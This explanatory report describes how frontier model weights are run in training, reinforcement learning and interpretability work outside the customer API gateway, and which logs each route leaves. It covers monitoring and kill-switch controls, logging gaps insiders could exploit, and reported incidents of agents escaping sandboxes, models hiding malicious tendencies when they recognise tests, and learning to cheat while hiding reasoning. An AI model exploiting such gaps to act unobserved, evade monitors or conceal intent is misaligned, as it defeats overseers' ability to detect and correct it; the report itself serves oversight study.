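# How frontier model weights are run outside the production API gateway

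## What does it mean to run a model outside the production API gateway?

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. A developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text. Most people who use such a model never handle its weights. They send text to the developer through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another, and they get text back. The production API gateway is the software that receives these requests, and the developer uses it to identify customers, apply limits and keep a log.

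Running a model outside the production API gateway means computing outputs from its weights without going through the entry point that customers use. The developer's training jobs, test suites and employee assistants can all run the same weights this way, as can an engineer looking for a fault. This is an ordinary part of building a model, but it matters for oversight because these routes leave different records from the gateway's, and sometimes much less detailed ones.

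### Weights, checkpoints and inference

Before a model can process a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

p(next token | tokens so far) = f(tokens so far; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and f for the architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that combines them with the input. In a process called inference, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The formula has no term for the requester's identity or purpose.

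Ordinary inference also leaves the weights θ unchanged, bit for bit, however many answers the model generates. Nobody can tell from the weights alone how often or why someone has run them, so any record has to come from the software around the model.

Training changes the weights, θ. The training program runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A run can last weeks and machines fail, so the program saves a copy of the weights at intervals. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a complete model that someone can load and run. A developer that has released one model may therefore hold many versions of it, including some saved before it was trained to refuse harmful requests.

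Using a model's weights also requires computing power and knowledge of the architecture, according to a report on weight theft by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024). It estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or half a terabyte at 4 bits, a compression at which RAND says models still perform decently. Half a terabyte fits on one disk, though running the model at a useful speed takes several specialised chips. An outsider has to find those chips, but many of a developer's technical staff already have accounts on a cluster that has them. The architecture is also in the company's own code, so access to the weights is the main remaining barrier for these staff.

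### One request through the gateway

Developers do not publish the full design of their gateways, but the general pattern is familiar from commercial web services and open-source model servers. Suppose an accounting firm's program uses a model to summarise an invoice. The program sends the text, the name of the model and an API key, a secret string that the developer issued to the firm. The gateway uses the key to find the firm's account, then checks that the account may use this model and has not exceeded its quota. A filter may also scan the text for forbidden content. The gateway then passes the text to a model server, a program that holds the weights in the memory of specialised chips. The server runs inference and sends tokens back to the gateway, which may filter these too. The gateway counts the tokens for the bill and returns the answer. It also adds an entry to the request log that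 includes the account, the time, the model and, depending on the developer's policy and the customer's contract, the input and output text.

In this sequence, the model server runs the weights and the gateway writes the log. If another program on the internal network can reach the model server, the server will respond to it in the same way, but the gateway's log will have no record of the exchange. The server may keep its own technical log, typically of times, lengths and errors. A researcher who loads the weights into a separate program on another machine uses neither the gateway nor the server, so the text is kept only if that program saves it.

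Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the same contrast from the regulator's side. Customers receive "tiered, metered, and logged access" through defined interfaces. Employees can sometimes rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools, and developers often use helpful-only versions for research. However, the paper compares laws and does not measure how much internal use companies record. The fact that companies log customers' access does not show that they fail to log employees' access.

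### Four kinds of record

A run outside the gateway can leave four kinds of records, and an investigator can learn something different from each.

| Record | What writes it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request log | The gateway, or a similar service for staff | Who asked which model what, when, and what it answered | Every run that did not pass through that service |
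| Job record | The software that allots machines on a cluster | Who ran which program with which model, and for how long | What the model received and produced |
| Storage-access log | The system that holds the files | Which account read or copied the weights, and when | Everything after the read |
| Experiment transcript | The experiment's own code | The model's inputs and outputs | Whatever its author chose not to keep |

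Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint to a working directory on Monday and starts fifty jobs during the week, each sending questions to the model. The storage-access log for the original file shows one read, the cluster has fifty job records under her account, and the gateway's request log has nothing. There are also fifty transcripts if her code saved them and she hasn't deleted any. To find out what she asked, an investigator needs the transcripts, plus the job records to check whether any transcripts are missing. If she had sent the same questions through an internal service with a request log, that log alone would have been enough.

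Security specialists tend to ask for the storage-access log first. RAND's report sets out five levels of protection, and even the lowest, meant to stop amateurs, includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At the next level, the company records all "sensitive interactions" in a log that allows new entries but no edits. The term covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. At this level, RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies on other servers, and asks the company either to block copies that break the rules or to search its network for them regularly.

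These benchmarks describe what a well-protected company would do. RAND drew them up with the help of 32 interviews, including 14 with senior staff at frontier AI companies, but they are not a survey of what companies do. They are meant to protect against theft. A thief has to read the file, so a log of reads is a good defence. The log is much less useful for finding out what an authorised employee asked a model that stayed inside the company.

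A request log may not identify the person behind a request. Kwon and Casper point to internal systems in which one AI system decides which others to call, with little human oversight. The log may then record only that one program called another, and tracing the request to a person requires further records.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on a developer to tell them whether it logs requests from internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies report how they monitor internal access and whether they log all interactions, which suggests that this information is not already generally available.

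### The routes

RAND considered five environments in which a company has to protect its weights:

- model training
- the research environment, meaning work on large models that are already trained, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples)
- internal deployment, for the organisation's own use
- public API deployment
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently

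Of these, only the public API sits behind the production gateway, and even there the gateway's log can be incomplete. RAND counts customers' fine-tuning as part of the public API. The gateway can log a customer's order for a fine-tuning job, but a training program runs the model many times during the job, and those runs appear in that program's records, not the gateway's. With on-premises deployment, the other organisation operates the machines, so the request log, if there is one, may never reach the developer.

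The list suits a study of theft, where the main concern is which systems hold the files. A study of use has to separate activities such as evaluation, staging and debugging, which the list leaves inside its larger categories. A harness that tests a model for dangerous abilities may run within a training job, on a research cluster or through the service for staff, with different records in each case. In staging, engineers serve a new model on a rehearsal version of the production system before its release. RAND mentions staging systems only among the many pieces of equipment through which an attacker might get in. In debugging, an engineer may send requests straight to a model server to find out why it fails.

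Stored copies, such as backups and old checkpoints, are a different case because nothing runs until someone loads them. RAND's list of attack methods includes additional, less secure copies, which it says leave the weights open to theft even if security is otherwise comprehensive. Logging has a similar gap, since even a perfect log of one copy doesn't record the use of another.

### Insiders with exclusive access

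A record of customers' requests is enough for billing and for catching customers who misuse the model. The most serious argument for recording more comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI. The report considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber offence and political strategy. Many parties with such systems could keep one another in check, but the report warns that a few people inside a developer or a government might have sole access to them.

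They give two reasons why access could narrow in this way. One is that as models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict access to them, first for the public and then for most employees. Chief executives may be exempt, since they have great power over their companies and could demand "unrestricted access without monitoring", citing productivity or legal liability. Heads of state could do the same on grounds of national security. The other reason is automation. Many researchers now need powerful models for their work, but if AI systems take over the research, few people besides the leaders may still have access. A small group could then have capabilities that nobody else knows about.

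The paper therefore calls for security against even the most senior insiders. For guardrail-free models, which will comply with any request, it suggests allowing access only through APIs that log and monitor use, or requiring permission from several people. A more fundamental option is for developers not to train such models at all. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult because technical staff fine-tune models all the time, and any fine-tuning process could in principle produce a model that departs from its intended rules.

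They also want companies to review logs over time, alongside each user's role and duties, because some misuse may show up only across many sessions. This is a strong reason to keep complete logs, since a reviewer who sees only one service's sessions may see only a harmless part of a harmful pattern. A log of customers' requests, for example, does not include an executive's direct use of a model on a research cluster.

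The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the report appeared, and it rests on scenarios rather than documented cases of a developer's leaders using a model in this way. One obvious objection is that an executive who can demand unmonitored access can also order the monitoring switched off. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but replies that removal is harder to justify once a safeguard is established and easy to maintain, and that many people would abuse such power only if they came upon the opportunity without seeking it. This seems right but incomplete, since the value of a log then depends on who holds it. Forethought proposes that a developer that does not share a powerful capability with trusted outside parties should at least give several of them the logs and transcripts of the capability's use.

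The law has changed a little since then. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, provide for large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the summaries don't include the underlying data and that neither law has a mechanism for checking them independently. What regulators know about internal use therefore still depends on what companies record and choose to report.

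### What to ask of each route

Gaps in the records tend to matter more when a route is used routinely. If scheduled jobs run a model thousands of times a day, one improper run is hard to notice without a record of its content. When a route is open only for emergencies, any use of it is worth asking about, even if its content wasn't recorded.

It also matters whether the developer could avoid the route. Training has to compute the model's outputs in order to correct them, so no gateway design can eliminate those runs. Other routes exist because they are convenient. RAND says that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, so it recommends restricted software interfaces for much of the work.

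The number of people who can reach the model also matters. RAND's experts disagreed over how many should have authorised access to the weights, and some wanted only the low tens. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish the approximate number of employees with access to internally deployed models, along with their seniority and any tiers of access. A single figure for a whole company would not distinguish the people who can query an internal assistant from those who can copy its weights, and the first group may be far larger.

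## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning jobs run the model?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train a model further after it has learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of good answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both run the weights constantly. Reinforcement learning also generates millions of full answers, hardly any of them to a question a person has just asked.

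### Supervised fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to answer questions politely might collect fifty thousand questions, each with a good answer. The training program takes a small batch of these and runs the model over them. This forward pass is the same calculation as in inference, except that the program already has the answer and doesn't need to pick tokens one by one. It looks up the probability that the model gave to each token in the example and combines these into a single number, the loss:

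L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the T tokens of the answer. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% after "The capital of France is", that token adds 0.22 to the sum. If it gives only 10%, the token adds 2.30. A second calculation, the backward pass, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The program then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

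θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the weights. A common rule of thumb is that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so roughly a third of the computation in this kind of training goes into running the model.

These forward passes generate no text. The program computes a loss from the model's probabilities and then discards them, so an investigator needs the dataset and the job's settings to find out what happened.

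The loss is a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers, however, so training teams also read samples. Every few hundred steps, the training program or a separate job gives the latest checkpoint a fixed list of prompts and saves what it writes. These are ordinary generated answers from a version of the model that customers may never see. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

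### One step of reinforcement learning

The most detailed accounts of reinforcement learning at scale come from companies that release their weights. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's system, and *Magistral* (2025) describes the French developer Mistral AI's. Developers that keep their weights closed may do any part of this differently, but they seem to share at least the basic split between training the model and generating its outputs. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's research jobs, including its reinforcement learning experiments, get model outputs from a separate inference engine.

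A step begins when the program draws tasks from a dataset, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. It sends them to inference servers inside the cluster, which run the same kind of software that companies use to serve customers. DeepSeek used vLLM, an open-source model server, and loaded the current weights into each copy. Each server generates several separate attempts at each task, called rollouts. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities.

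When the task calls for tools, one rollout may contain dozens of turns. In each turn, the model writes a command, a program runs it in a sandbox (an environment that limits what the command can affect), and the result goes back to the model as input. The sandbox can keep its own record of commands and network connections, separate from the rollout's text.

Graders score the finished rollouts. For a mathematics problem, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the correct one. For a piece of writing, it is often another language model, so a grading job may run a second set of weights as many times as the first. DeepSeek's method then compares each rollout with the others on the same task:

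Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts for that task. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are right, each scoring 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The trainer, a program on another set of chips, changes the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the comparison contributes nothing to the weight update, even though the servers still had to generate all 16 answers.

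The trainer has to run the model over each rollout again to compute the update. DeepSeek also ran an older copy of the model over the same text, to keep the new weights from drifting too far from the old ones. Each token therefore passed through a version of the model at least three times, and only the first pass produced new text.

Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the inference servers and the next step begins. The timing varies between systems. DeepSeek generated enough rollouts for sixteen steps at once, so by the last step the trainer was using answers from weights fifteen updates old. Mistral's inference servers generate text continuously and load new weights mid-answer, so several versions of the model can contribute to one rollout. An accurate log would therefore need to give the model version for each stretch of text, not just for each answer.

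### How much text a run produces

DeepSeek published enough settings for R1-Zero, an experimental model that it trained by reinforcement learning alone from a base model, to estimate the size of a full record. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps:

32 × 16 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 rollouts

Rollouts varied in length. DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 afterwards. If every rollout had reached its cap, the run would have produced about 211 billion tokens. At an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, a figure assumed here for illustration, the total would be about 53 billion.

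At about four bytes per token of English text, the whole run would need around 210 gigabytes with the assumed average, and 850 gigabytes at most. The model's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Storing everything the model wrote during the run would therefore take about as much space as one or two checkpoints, and compression would reduce that.

Newer runs probably involve more text, since agents that use tools write longer rollouts and read long tool results. A run with a thousand times as much text as R1-Zero's upper limit would need about 850 terabytes of storage. At a typical cloud list price of a little over $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost roughly $20,000 a month, which is small for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on research computing.

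A developer can therefore realistically keep all the text a model wrote during training, so storage is not a convincing reason to discard it. Storage is a good reason to discard the activations, which are too large to realistically keep in full. R1-Zero has 61 layers, each of which outputs 7,168 numbers per token, and saving these alone at two bytes each would take some 200,000 times as much space as the text.

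Other obstacles are more serious. Nobody can read five million answers, so a developer has to use other models to examine them, which takes substantial computing. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, with large variations between workloads. Rollouts may also contain dangerous technical material or private data from the training set, so a central archive of them needs its own protection. Finally, a rule that every training program must save its rollouts is hard to enforce if each team writes its own program. According to Raj, OpenAI described its research workloads as decentralised and frequently changing, and considered them an unsuitable place for critical safety controls.

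### How developers divide their computing

A developer's spending helps show the scale of these routes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to research and development and the rest to serving products to about a billion users. In 2024, research and development had the larger share.

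Epoch AI estimates that research and development used about $5 billion of computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went to scaling experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write), basic research and other work. A log that covered only the final runs would therefore omit most of a developer's research computing. The underlying figures for 2024 come from press reports: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing spread over several years.

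Hardware has since grown substantially. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's median estimate (range 1.25 to 2.2 million). If research and development still used half of it in December, as it did over the year as a whole, it had the equivalent of about 870,000 chips. Epoch AI calculates that a million would be enough to run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

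These estimates don't show how many times anyone ran a model. They use "inference" to mean serving customers, and count the rollouts of a reinforcement learning run as research and development, even though rollouts are technically inference. The research figure also includes backward passes and experiments on small models that pose little risk. The estimates do show that OpenAI uses about as much computing for other work as for serving customers. They cover only OpenAI, because Epoch AI's announcement gives total computing for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI but doesn't split it this way.

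### What a job leaves behind

A training job normally leaves several records besides the cluster's job record. Most teams use an experiment tracker, which stores the settings and plots averages such as the loss, the mean score and the mean length of rollouts. Checkpoints are also a record, since they show how training changed the model. An investigator can learn a lot about the run from these records without learning what the model wrote in any particular rollout.

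Whether that text survives depends on the training program. Two widely used open-source libraries don't save it by default. In the 2025 versions of TRL, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, a reinforcement learning job logs answers only if the user turns on a setting, and even then it logs only a sample. verl, a library that began at ByteDance, writes rollouts to disk only if the user names a folder for them. These defaults suit researchers who want a quick and tidy experiment, but they are not evidence of what a frontier developer does with its own software. Developers have a reason to keep some rollouts, because they read them to find out whether a model has learned to cheat.

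A request log like a gateway's would suit these runs poorly because it is designed for requests that somebody made. In a reinforcement learning run, a program draws the tasks from a dataset, which other models may have partly written, and nobody waits for the answers. The closest thing to a requester is the employee who started the job. In a run like R1-Zero's, the log would list her name beside all 5.3 million rollouts, though she may have read only fifty of them.

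A person can still use a training job to ask the model a question. Whoever starts the job usually chooses the checkpoint and the tasks, and often the prompts for the periodic samples too. As a normal part of the work, a researcher may add her own question to see whether the model has become ruder since yesterday. She may also be able to send a prompt straight to one of the job's inference servers while the job is running, or load a saved checkpoint in a second job. The inference server processes a question typed by an employee in the same way as one from the dataset.

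The job record alone would not show such a question. In the simplest case, an investigator would compare the saved rollouts and samples with the approved version of the dataset and look for prompts that don't belong. This works only if the developer keeps both and the researcher can't alter them afterwards. A prompt sent directly to a server may be missing from the experiment's transcripts because the training program didn't send it, so the investigator would need the inference server's own log.

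OpenAI has built a control at that level, a central service for its research clusters called Control Room, which it announced in November 2026. As Raj describes it, a job must get an ID from Control Room when it starts and include that ID in each request for model output. The inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine starts rejecting its requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the engine rejects all requests. Every research workload in which models act as agents must also be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

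OpenAI designed Control Room as an off switch, but it also helps with oversight by connecting every inference request on the research clusters to a known job. However, a researcher's private question, sent from within an authorised job, would carry the same job ID as the rest of that job's traffic. Finding it would also require a record of prompts and outputs, which the published description of Control Room doesn't mention.

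### OpenAI's proposals for monitoring training

OpenAI proposed safety cases for training in September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company borrows the term "safety case" from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It calls the full version an "aspirational north star" because AI models develop new abilities at each level of capability, which makes it difficult to match those industries' rigour.

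The guidelines recommend complete and durable records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts in a tamper-proof way, for example in write-once storage, where nobody can change a saved file. The stated aims are to make investigations reliable and to prevent accidental edits. The transcripts would show an investigator what the model wrote and did in a rollout. To find out who could have interfered with the run, the investigator would also need the uneditable log that RAND recommends, which covers access to the weights and to the code around them.

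OpenAI also recommends live monitoring with high recall, which means catching nearly all misaligned actions (those that depart from what the developer intended), even if it also raises false alarms. A serious alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm. The company also proposes that the training software's automated graders should not have access to the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before it answers. If a grader marked the model down for reasoning about how to cheat, the model might learn to leave the reasoning out and cheat anyway, which would make even complete transcripts less informative.

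The guidelines also propose that developers test their sandboxes by having checkpoints from frontier training runs attack them, subject to a safety analysis. These checkpoints would run outside the training job, so the job's transcripts wouldn't cover what they do.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a frontier run would need sign-off from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would prefer to add the board and members of the technical staff so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also don't cover a small supervised fine-tuning job on a model that is already trained, although such a job can be enough to remove the model's refusals.

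These are proposals for what a safety case should contain, so they don't prove that OpenAI already keeps every rollout in write-once storage. OpenAI has been more concrete about monitoring. In August 2026, it admitted that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't covered all the training and inference in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, which was more capable, it also required monitoring for all inference with tools.

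OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) gives further details of the company's monitoring system. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers every reinforcement learning run with a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. For most traffic, the first layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking* explains that frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to a reviewing model. The reviewing model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up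 space. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events from the available transcripts.

This system has caught at least one problem. According to the company's account in The Tribune, a model in a supposedly isolated environment found a way onto the internet in September. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The monitoring also implies that OpenAI's software can read the text of frontier rollouts as they happen and that it retains at least some of that text temporarily. An investigation that begins months later would depend more on how long the company keeps the transcripts and who can search them.

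The monitors check for misbehaviour by the model, and OpenAI lists unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards among their targets. An employee who asks a half-trained checkpoint a harmful question and gets a straightforward answer may not trigger the monitors, because the model has done what it was asked to do. Reviewers could detect this misuse by comparing the same transcripts with the job's approved purpose, but the guidelines and monitoring plans OpenAI has described mainly concern the behaviour of agents.

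Outsiders may soon be able to check part of this. OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators, including METR, which tests what AI systems can do and how well developers control them. METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one of alignment and one of monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can get checkpoints, source code, training data and access to the monitoring systems. METR could use these to test whether a run's transcripts are complete, for instance by comparing the number of rollouts the trainer used with the number stored.

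## How do research and interpretability clusters use the weights?

Researchers run models to find out how they work, usually on the same kinds of cluster used for training, and they often need more than the models' answers. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. They read and alter numbers that customers never receive, so even a complete record of prompts and answers would leave out much of what they did.

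### What a text interface does not return

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. At the first layer, the list represents little more than the token itself. By the last, the software can convert it directly into probabilities for the next token. An API returns the chosen token, sometimes with a few of the probabilities, and the software discards the activations (the values computed) from the layers in between.

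Researchers read these activations to find out what information the model has at a given point. They compute gradients to find out which activations matter. A gradient measures how much an output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but an interpretability researcher can compute them without changing the weights.

She may also change an activation while the model is running, to test whether it causes a behaviour. Setting part of it to zero is called ablation. Pushing it in a chosen direction is called steering:

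h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token, v is a direction associated with some concept, and α sets the strength of the edit. The weights file stays the same, and the edit disappears when the run ends. Other projects change the weights by fine-tuning a copy of the model, then compare it with the original.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sort researchers' access into five categories: sampling text, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background material such as training data and checkpoints from different stages of training. They point out that a researcher can sometimes use internals without seeing them, for example by ablating part of a model without knowing its original values or training a probe on activations she never views. A developer could therefore allow some experiments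 on a model's internals without disclosing its weights or activations.

### Which research needs the internals

Bucknall and Trager examined how researchers accessed the models they used in 66 safety papers. They started with papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then added papers that cited those.

| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Open-source model | Mixture |
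|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the interpretability or alignment papers relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers, which tried to make models more honest or helpful, involved fine-tuning. Evaluation papers mostly measured behaviour, so many needed only a model's text output. Researchers at companies used their own company's models in 26 of their 37 papers. These counts cover only papers published before April 2023, so they leave out unpublished company research and don't show how often anyone ran a model.

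The twelve researchers they interviewed said much the same. One said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", including full access to the model's code, though an API might become good enough in future. The interviewees disagreed about how much a developer could hide. One thought researchers could map where a model stores a piece of information without seeing the numbers themselves. Another replied that any such service would still reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components.

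In 2023, much of this work was far from the frontier. Some experiments used single-layer models, and one interviewee said that no interpretability technique was mature enough to be practical on the largest models. Researchers have since applied these techniques to frontier models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with further tests on Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic has sold all four to customers, and its researchers read, altered and computed gradients through the models' activations.

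Anthropic also does this work before it releases a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text, which the company used in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated answers. The company plans to use the tool in future audits to check whether models recognise tests without saying so.

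At Anthropic, at least, interpretability work on frontier weights is a normal part of preparing a release. The company would struggle to give this up, because the interpretability audits are meant to find things the model's text doesn't reveal.

### One experiment, step by step

In one experiment from the July 2026 study, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. They wanted to know whether they could find the sport in the model's activations before it answered, and whether changing those activations would change the answer. The study describes the calculations but not the software or logs around them, so the records below are inferred from common open-source tools and clusters.

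A researcher starts a job on the cluster and loads the checkpoint into its chips' memory. This leaves a job record and an entry in the storage-access log. She may then keep the session open for days and run hundreds of experiments on the loaded model without reading the checkpoint from storage again.

Next she attaches her own code to one or more layers. In PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, this code is called a hook. It runs every time the layer finishes its calculation, and it can save the layer's output or replace it. Attaching a hook doesn't normally create a log entry, so the only record is the researcher's code. She may work in a notebook, a document that lets her run short pieces of code one at a time. If she edits the hook there and runs it again, the notebook keeps only the latest version unless she saves the earlier ones.

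To make sense of the activations, Anthropic's researchers first built what they call a Jacobian lens. They ran the model on a thousand text samples and computed how a small change at each layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They then averaged the results:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is its value at the last layer for a token t′ at or after t. The result is one large table of numbers for each layer. Multiplying an activation by the table for its layer and applying the model's normal last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output. This stage leaves saved tables and a job record. It produces no answers to log because the program uses the thousand samples only to compute gradients.

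The researcher then runs the prompt about a sport. The hook reads the activation at the colon just before the answer, the lens ranks "Soccer" highly, and the model answers "Soccer". The researcher's code determines whether the text is saved.

In the next run, the researcher swaps "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside the model. The lens gives each word a direction in the residual stream, and the code measures how much of each direction is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation contains 6 units of Soccer and 1 of Rugby. The code exchanges the two:

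h_new = h − 5v_Soccer + 5v_Rugby

The rest of the activation stays the same. The later layers continue from the altered numbers, and the model answers "Rugby". A saved transcript would show the same prompt with a different sport, as if the model had made another choice. An investigator would need the code for the hook and the settings for that run to see that someone had intervened.

Finally, the researcher compares outputs across many trials. In 14 categories, such as animals and countries, the swap put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The team also split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens captures and the remainder. Swapping the first part worked on 59% of trials and swapping the remainder on 5%, although the remainder made up about 93% of the representation. Percentages like these go into a results file and perhaps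 a paper, after which the researcher can delete the individual answers unless a rule requires keeping them.

### When the transcript is not enough

Other experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* obtained information that never appeared in the model's text. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. The model wrote only the copied sentence, so a reviewer with a complete transcript would see the instruction but not the result.

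Edits can also bring out behaviour that the unaltered model doesn't show. When the researchers ablated activations associated with recognising a test, the model sometimes revealed malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed. In another experiment, Anthropic prevented Claude from using any of the activity that the lens detects, and it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. Because the same weights can behave quite differently with a hook attached, an investigator can't tell from the checkpoint's name alone what kind of model the researcher was talking to.

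A useful record of an interpretability run would identify the checkpoint and include the prompts, outputs, hook code and hook settings, which are all small. The activations are too large to keep in full, but an investigator could usually regenerate them from this record by rerunning the experiment, though they may not match exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that tiny numerical differences between runs determined whether Opus 4.6 answered one toy prompt with an odd or an even number, and they couldn't reproduce the result on the public API.

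Their tool also shows how research on one model can create others. They start with two copies of the model under study, the second cut off at the layer of interest. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error between the two:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

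The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its score is the accuracy of the reconstructor's estimate, AR(z). After training, the developer has a second full-sized model derived from its frontier weights, plus a partial one. The verbalizer can retain knowledge from the original model. In one test, it named a fictitious academic study that the original had seen in training, although the verbalizer's own training data never mentioned it. Such a derived model presumably needs much the same protection as its source, including its own storage-access log.

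The tool generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for conversations much longer than that. They usually sample a few positions instead.

To compare tests with ordinary use, the researchers ran the tool on internal coding sessions and on randomly chosen conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. A gateway might have logged a user's conversation when it took place, but the later run on research machines would appear only in research records.

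As in reinforcement learning, the person who starts a job might not choose its prompts. In one experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent questioned the model, examined its activations and decided what to try next.

### RAND's remark on research software

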